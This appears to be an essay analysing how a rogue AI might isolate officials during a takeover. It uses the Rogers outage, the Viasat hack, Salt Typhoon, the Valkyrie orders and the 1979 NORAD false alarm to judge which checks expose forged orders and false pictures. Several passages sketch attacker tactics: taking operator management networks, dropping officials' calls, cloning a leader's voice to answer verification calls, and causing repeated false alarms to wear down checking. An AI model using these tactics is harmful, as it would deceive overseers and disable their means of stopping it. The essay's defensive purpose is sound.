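Most Canadians could still communicate during the Rogers outage. It removed about a quarter of the country's observable internet connectivity, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Rogers Telecommunications restores service after 19 hour outage disrupting life in Canada*. People crowded into cafés and libraries that were still online, and a Toronto health-care network asked its on-call doctors to come to the hospital for their shifts.

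Losing a quarter of a country's connections could still badly disrupt a response that needs everyone. Suppose each of ten people has a one-in-four chance of depending entirely on the failed company. A shutdown that all ten must approve could go ahead only about 6% of the time, compared with about 78% if any seven were enough. These figures assume that the ten people chose their phone companies independently. If their employer gives them all phones on the same network, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody can reach any of them.

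Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams backup phones and connections from other companies. It had also started to separate its mobile and fixed cores but hadn't finished when Xona Partners wrote their review. *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers from the regulator, the CRTC, concluded that the company had addressed the cause of the outage.

### The attack on Viasat

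Hackers used the management network of Viasat, an American satellite company, to attack its customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that controls the modems, and sent genuine management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. A flood of malicious traffic was already making it hard for modems to stay online.

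Most of the active modems in Ukraine dropped off the network, along with tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The satellite was undamaged, and a factory reset could restore a modem, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions* reports that the attack also affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept turning, but their operators lost the remote connection.

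Operators need a management network that keeps working when the main network fails and that an intruder can't easily enter, and it is hard to build one that does both. At Rogers, the management network failed along with the equipment it was meant to repair. Viasat's kept working, and the attacker used it to send commands to thousands of modems at once. A rogue AI would have good reason to look for the management network first.

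### What Ukraine lost

Ukrainian officials' accounts of the damage seem to contradict each other. On 15 March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior cybersecurity official, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications", Euronews (2022) reported. Many people took him to mean military communications. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, also said the attack had disrupted Ukraine's ability to communicate with its troops, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian cyberattack takes down satellite communications in Ukraine*.

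Zhora later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the armed forces had used satellites only as a backup. Their main channel was landlines, which kept working, so political leaders and commanders could still coordinate. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it didn't own enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile networks never went down.

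Critics replied that Zhora was retreating from his earlier statement, and that a landline can't reach a soldier at the front. Ukrainian commanders who defended Kyiv said that Russia had "completely jammed" their communications and left officers with no link to front-line troops, so some had to travel to their soldiers' positions to give orders. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, notes that these commanders blamed jamming and didn't mention Viasat. He thinks it plausible that losing the satellite modems made their problems worse, but nobody has confirmed it.

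The statements conflict less than they seem to. Zhora's original remark didn't mention the army, and his later account fits the links between leaders and headquarters. The commanders were describing the links from headquarters to soldiers in the field. But Bateman warns that Ukraine's government had reasons to present an upbeat picture, so Zhora may have understated the harm. Most people who would respond to a rogue AI work in offices, data centres and ministries, where landlines reach them. Repair crews on the road would be in a position more like the soldiers'.

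Other attacks on Ukraine's communications also caused only temporary losses. Hackers disrupted the internet provider Triolan at the same time as Viasat and again two weeks later, for perhaps a day or two each time. In late March, an attack on Ukrtelecom, the largest landline operator, combined with the company's own countermeasures to cut its connectivity by 85%, but service was mostly back the next day. Russia's physical attacks on telecoms equipment and power supplies caused dozens of further outages. Bateman attributes the networks' resilience partly to their many owners and decentralised design, and partly to engineers' quick repairs. Terminals for Starlink, a separate satellite network, began arriving four days after the Viasat attack.

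Viasat's failure therefore mattered much less than it would have if Ukraine had relied on satellites alone. Interac's customers, however, lost service because its several circuits all depended on Rogers and failed when Rogers did.

It is less clear how far Ukraine's experience applies to an attack by an AI. Bateman thinks Russia could keep up a high rate of cyberattacks for only a few weeks. Microsoft found that destructive attacks hit 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week of the invasion, but only about three attacks a week followed over the next five weeks. An AI with thousands of copies might not slow down like this, and in a fast takeover it might need only the first week. Still, Ukraine's landlines and mobile networks survived that first week, when Russia was attacking hardest and had chosen when to start.

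### Salt Typhoon: listening without blocking

Rogers' customers knew within hours that something was wrong, but an attacker who only listens can stay hidden much longer. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, broke into hundreds of companies, including Viasat and the American telephone companies AT&T and Verizon. The group wanted phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

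There seem to be no public reports of Salt Typhoon blocking or altering calls, and spies have reason to avoid both, since a missing or changed message might expose them. The campaign is therefore good evidence that an attacker can read communications on a large scale, but only weak evidence that one could forge or stop them on the same scale.

Phone records would be very useful to an AI that wanted to isolate people later. They show whom a minister calls in a crisis, so the AI would know whose phone to cut off or whose voice to imitate. An encrypted app such as Signal would stop an intruder at the phone company from reading officials' messages, but it wouldn't hide ordinary phone calls or stop the intruder from cutting the connection.

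T-Mobile largely avoided a serious breach. Its staff searched for suspicious activity for months, and in 2024 its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system so that no software could reconnect it remotely. But they first had to know which cable to cut, which would have been much harder if an AI had controlled their search tools.

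People had worried for years about the weaknesses that helped such hackers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported in November that the US government had been warned four years earlier that poor security in the national telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. In August 2026, a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network links in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*.

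### Silencing every channel at once

An attacker trying to cut a whole country's communications would have to stop mobile phones, landlines, satellites, two-way radio and broadcasting within a short time of each other, and no single company runs all five. The Rogers failure was about as bad as one company's failure can be, yet about three-quarters of Canada's internet connectivity kept working. An attacker would need either to break into many companies at once or to find something they all share.

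Xona Partners note that the two brands of router Rogers used are among the most common in the world's telephone networks, so a serious flaw in either could affect many operators. But two people with handheld radios don't need a router, and a radio station in London, Ontario, stayed on the air with an MP3 player. To stop radios, an attacker has to jam them, which takes powerful transmitters within range of the people it wants to silence. Russia had an army around Kyiv that could do this, and its jamming also interfered with its own troops' communications.

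Electricity is probably the closest thing to a single point of failure. Telephone masts, exchanges and television stations all need it, and their batteries and generator fuel eventually run out. An AI needs electricity too. A handheld radio transmits with about five watts, while a single advanced AI chip can use several hundred, and a large model needs many chips. In the Clippy story, losing the internet harms people more than it disrupts the AI. A long power cut could easily do the opposite, unless the AI had its own power stations and people or robots to run them.

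A communications blackout would also take away much of what makes an AI dangerous. Clippy uses the internet to rent computers, move money and steer hijacked drones. ELOPe needs working email to forge requests, and Agent-5 can't reassure a cabinet member whose screen is blank. The AI also couldn't monitor people by reading their messages or listening through their phones. Above all, everyone would know there was an emergency. Doctors in Toronto went to the hospital when their phones stopped working, and officials would probably gather in one building for the same reason.

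Russian troops depended on Starlink, a network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, until Musk restricted their unauthorised use of it in February 2026. Spencer and Goedemans (2026), in *Russian army faces comms crisis amid Starlink cut and Kremlin crackdown*, describe a growing communications crisis, made worse by disruptions to the messaging app Telegram. However, the Kyiv Independent, in *Don't believe in fairy tales*, did not expect the Russian front to collapse. Russia's dispersed infantry attacks hardly needed Starlink, and many of its drones trailed a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. An AI with similar alternatives would lose less in a blackout, but it would have to build them before anyone stopped it.

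An AI would do better to cut people off while keeping the networks running for itself. Ukrtelecom did something similar when it restricted service to most private and business customers to keep its network available to the military. An AI in control of an operator's management systems might be able to drop officials' calls and let its own traffic through. It would need that control at every company the officials could use, and would have to keep it while engineers tried to take it back. Those engineers could still drive to a data centre with cable cutters, as T-Mobile's did.

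Early in a takeover, an AI needs rented computers, money and human helpers, and it would lose all of them in a general blackout. Later, with its own chips, power and robots, it could shut everything down and keep operating, but by then people might have little chance of stopping it even if their phones still worked.

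## False orders in 1944 and a false missile warning in 1979

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 wanted to cut off his headquarters while keeping their own access to the army's telephones and teleprinters, much as an AI might block officials' calls while letting its own messages through. They also needed thousands of soldiers to obey orders based on a lie. On 9 November 1979, American officers had a few minutes to decide whether the Soviet missiles on their screens were real. Both falsehoods were exposed because people checked them, though in very different ways.

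### The Valkyrie orders

The German army had an emergency plan, Valkyrie, for putting down unrest at home, such as a revolt by foreign forced labourers. The conspirators adapted it so that troops would occupy the ministries, disarm the SS and arrest Nazi leaders. Most of the soldiers would know nothing of the plot. They would get orders in the usual form and from the usual office, announcing that Hitler was dead and that a clique of party leaders was trying to seize power.

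Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg planted a bomb at the Wolf's Lair, Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and flew to Berlin believing it had killed him. General Erich Fellgiebel, who ran the armed forces' communications, stayed behind to cut the headquarters off from outside contact. Most of the times below are approximate.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The bomb explodes, fatally wounding four people but only slightly injuring Hitler |
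| 13:00 | Fellgiebel blocks many of the headquarters' lines, but he has seen Hitler alive and gets word of it to Berlin |
| 16:00 | The conspirators begin sending the Valkyrie orders, and the headquarters has its lines back |
| 16:30 | Stauffenberg reaches the army offices in Berlin and insists that Hitler is dead |
| Late afternoon | The headquarters starts sending counter-orders |
| 18:45 | German radio announces that Hitler has survived |
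| 19:00 | Major Otto Ernst Remer speaks to Hitler by telephone |
| 23:00 | Loyal officers overpower the conspirators in their own offices |

The blackout lasted about three hours and never covered every line. Early in the afternoon, somebody at the headquarters telephoned Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, with the news. Fellgiebel was working inside the headquarters he was trying to cut off, so once Hitler had survived, he couldn't keep refusing to connect Hitler's calls without giving himself away.

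The conspirators overestimated the blackout. General Friedrich Olbricht needed the approval of General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the army's forces inside Germany, so he told Fromm that Hitler was dead. By most accounts, Olbricht was so sure the lines were down that he offered to put through a call to Hitler's headquarters. Field Marshal Keitel answered and told Fromm that Hitler was alive. Fromm refused to help, so the conspirators used his name without his consent and locked him up.

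The conspirators had already wasted the three hours in which the headquarters was hardest to reach. Stauffenberg was on a plane and out of contact, and Fellgiebel's news contradicted everything they had planned for. Olbricht had also sent out Valkyrie orders five days earlier, before an attempt that never took place, and didn't want to have to pass them off as an exercise again. After four o'clock, clerks spent hours enciphering the long orders and sending them by teleprinter, and some arrived after the counter-orders.

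Even so, the false orders worked for a while. In Vienna, officers, most of whom knew nothing of the plot, arrested SS and party leaders that evening, then released them when they learned that Hitler was alive. In Paris, troops locked up more than a thousand SS and security men. Paris is weaker evidence that false orders work, because the general in charge there belonged to the conspiracy.

### Major Remer's telephone call

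Remer commanded the guard battalion in Berlin. The city commandant, another conspirator, ordered him to seal off the government quarter, and he did. A lieutenant named Hans Hagen suspected a military coup because he thought he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in uniform. Hagen was apparently wrong about the field marshal, but he persuaded Remer to let him ask Goebbels what was going on.

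Remer went to see Goebbels at about seven. Goebbels told him that Hitler was alive and rang Hitler's headquarters to prove it. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice, and Remer did, because Hitler had presented him with a medal some months before. Hitler told him to restore order in Berlin, and Remer's battalion, which had been surrounding ministries, soon surrounded the conspirators instead. Many of the details come from Remer himself, who later helped found a neo-Nazi party and had reason to exaggerate his role, but the call certainly happened and the battalion did change sides.

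Authenticating the orders, even with modern digital signatures, wouldn't have helped Remer, because they came from the right office and the commandant who passed them on really was his superior. The orders were all valid only if Hitler was dead, and Remer found the conspirators out by checking whether he was.

This made the plotters' lie unusually easy to disprove. An AI could choose a lie that no single telephone call could disprove. For example, it could claim that the evidence against a model is inconclusive, as OpenBrain's committee believes in *AI 2027*.

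A recognised voice is also much weaker evidence than it was in 1944. Suppose Remer had thought Hitler equally likely to be alive or dead, would have recognised the real voice 90% of the time, and was certain that somebody would fake the call if Hitler were dead. If an impressionist could have fooled him 5% of the time, recognising the voice should have made him about 95% sure that Hitler was alive. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues matched a cloned voice to its owner 83% of the time. If a fake could have fooled Remer that often, he should have been only 52% sure.

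Someone in Goebbels's position today could therefore have impersonated Hitler on the telephone all evening, even if Hitler had been dead. Goebbels chose the number, placed the call and handed Remer the receiver, and he badly wanted Remer to believe what he heard. Fromm's check was better because Olbricht, who placed the call, was trying to prove that Hitler was dead.

### A test attack on live screens

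On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the attack appeared at four command posts at once, so it didn't look like a local glitch. An officer in Colorado who called the Pentagon to ask whether anyone there could see the missiles would have got an honest yes, because all four posts were showing the output of the same computer system.

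Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter on how officers found the error. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed things that didn't fit a real attack. NORAD's own staff began to notice them at about the same time. The satellites that watched for launches and the radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines.

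Meanwhile, the Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, an emergency discussion with senior commanders. The participants concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. They never called a missile attack conference, the next level up, which would have included the president.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six. Its figure covers the time until NORAD declared itself confident that no strategic attack was under way, so the two accounts may differ only in their endpoints. It also reports that the test data stayed on the live system for three minutes.

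### Why the sensors could settle it

The warning system looked for two different physical signs of the same missile, an approach its designers called dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while ground radars track the missile itself. Something else that resembles a rocket's heat, such as a fire, usually won't produce a radar track.

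How the sensors were connected to the command posts mattered as much as the physics. By 1980, the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as to NORAD's computers, so officers could see it without relying on the system that had gone wrong. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent out the results. If every sensor had worked that way, the other three posts would have had no data of their own to check NORAD's display against.

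The officers' decision was also easier because relations with Moscow were fairly calm that day. Suppose the screens show a false attack on one morning in 1,000, and each type of sensor would miss a real attack 1% of the time. The table gives the probability that an attack shown on the screens is real.

| What officers have seen | Quiet morning, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack beforehand | Severe crisis, with a 1% chance beforehand |
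|---|---|---|
| Attack on the screens | 0.1% | 91% |
| Satellites see nothing | 0.001% | 9% |
| Radars also see nothing | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

On a quiet morning, the officers should doubt the screens before they check anything else. In a crisis, they need both types of sensor and must know that the sensors are working, because a satellite that an intruder has blinded would also detect nothing. If the officers could trust neither the satellites nor the radars then, they would be left with the 91%.

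The Soviet Union had a similar scare in 1983, with fewer ways to check the warning. This time the sensor itself was wrong, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused new Soviet satellites to report a handful of American missiles, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass on the alarm because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Forden suggests that the result might have been different if the display had shown hundreds, and notes that the Soviet Union later seems to have added satellites that could look from a second angle.

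### What forces did, and a disputed call at 3 a.m.

Some forces moved before the officers had finished checking. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), written to brief NATO allies, the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and returned within minutes. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

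Later accounts differ. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and Wright writes that bomber crews went to their planes. Both may have confused the incident with another false alarm on 3 June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines, as Hart and Goldwater record. Forden reports only that missile crews received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his report was secret and admitted mistakes, so it is probably the better source on this point.

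The events in the best-known story about the incident may also have happened in June. Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Odom told him that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to report that other warning systems had detected no launches.

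The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dated the call to November 1979, but Forden puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Kimball revised his essay after more documents were released and redated the call to 3 June 1980, though he still attributes it to the cause of the November alarm. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits a 3 a.m. call much better. A faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos in messages about the number of missiles, and 2,200 is the kind of number it would have produced, though the 250 is harder to explain.

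Newspapers also reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The practical remedy was to move software testing to a separate building away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

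Brown concluded that the people and the backup systems had worked well. But in a State Department (1979) memo, the adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts weren't rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The alarm also caused trouble with Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a worried message, citing reports that neither the president nor the defence secretary had been told. Although the message was genuine and reached the right people, Odom dismissed it in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign. He may have been partly right, but an attacker who wanted to set the two countries against each other would have welcomed the exchange.

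### Asking a person and looking at a sensor

Remer had to ask Hitler what he wanted, because no instrument could show it. In 1979, asking people was nearly useless until somebody checked evidence beyond the screens, because everyone who saw the display would have reported the same attack in good faith. Confirming with the leader, as Remer did, is therefore a suitable check on a forged order, but a false picture of events has to be checked against other evidence, as NORAD did.

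Officials facing a rogue AI would need both. If a data centre manager reports that he has shut down his machines, a call to him can confirm that he sent the report, but he may only be repeating what his dashboard shows. An electricity meter with no network connection, or a member of staff who walks in and finds the fans silent, would be better evidence that the machines are off. A temperature sensor that reports through the company's network could mislead officials as NORAD's display did, because an AI that controlled the network could alter the sensor's readings as well as the dashboard.

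In both cases, people checked the false information against a source it hadn't reached. The conspirators controlled the army's teleprinters in Berlin, but they left Goebbels with a working telephone even after their troops had surrounded the area. In 1979, the test data got into NORAD's computers but not into the satellites and radars.

The officers in 1979 had less time than Remer, who had hours to make a call that took minutes. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner. Gates said the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so a six-minute check could use up nearly all of that time. An AI like Clippy, which needs about a week, would leave officials more time for any single check than the officers had in 1979, but the officials might have thousands of messages to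 verify.

Remer and the American officers acted before they were certain. Remer sealed off the ministries and then turned his men around. NORAD launched fighters and called them back. Reversible steps make it much less risky to check slowly, and they resemble the precautions that RAND's players favoured when they didn't know who had attacked. Isolating a data centre for an hour is reversible, unlike using an electromagnetic pulse weapon.

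Someone also has to be willing to doubt what they are told. In 1944 this depended on luck, because Hagen's suspicion seems to have started with a mistake about a passing car. Other officers received the same orders and carried them out. At NORAD, doubting warnings was part of the job, so officers could ask what the satellites showed without accusing a superior of lying. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences that duty officers held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, about three every two weeks, along with 1,544 routine conferences.

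The procedures still had gaps. Until the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD couldn't see what its system was sending to the other command posts. During one of those alarms, Strategic Air Command called to ask about the missiles on its display, and NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of any launch. NORAD later installed a screen that showed its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their bombers. A company that lets an AI send messages for its staff could copy the first measure by having a separate system record what actually goes out.

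### An attacker that adapts

An AI would have avoided several of the conspirators' problems. The conspirators were few, one was out of contact in the air for more than two hours, and their orders had to wait for clerks to encipher them. An AI could have sent every order simultaneously and learned immediately who had obeyed. It probably wouldn't have offered a doubtful general a telephone call without first making sure who would answer. If it had controlled the telephone exchange, it could have intercepted Remer's call to Hitler and confirmed the orders in an imitation of Hitler's voice.

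An AI would also lack some of the conspirators' advantages. They held real ranks, soldiers had obeyed them for years, and they could walk into an office and lock up a general. An AI without robots or human allies would have to find someone else to do that, and each additional person involved might phone someone to check the orders.

The 1979 error is an even more limited guide, because nobody was trying to make it convincing. The simulated attack filled the screens but did not affect any satellite or radar. An intruder who knew how the officers checked warnings would try to corrupt the sensor data too, or wait for a real Soviet missile test and exaggerate it. In March 1980, one of four missiles launched in a Soviet training exercise seemed for a time to be heading for the United States. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argued that a false alarm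 during such a test or a political crisis could have ended much worse.

A patient attacker might not need anyone to believe a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater found confusion at the command posts in June 1980 even after the officers had decided that the missiles weren't real, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. An AI could exploit this by setting off a false alarm every few hours for several days. Officials would check each one and correctly find nothing, but by the fourth day they might take much longer to check the satellites.
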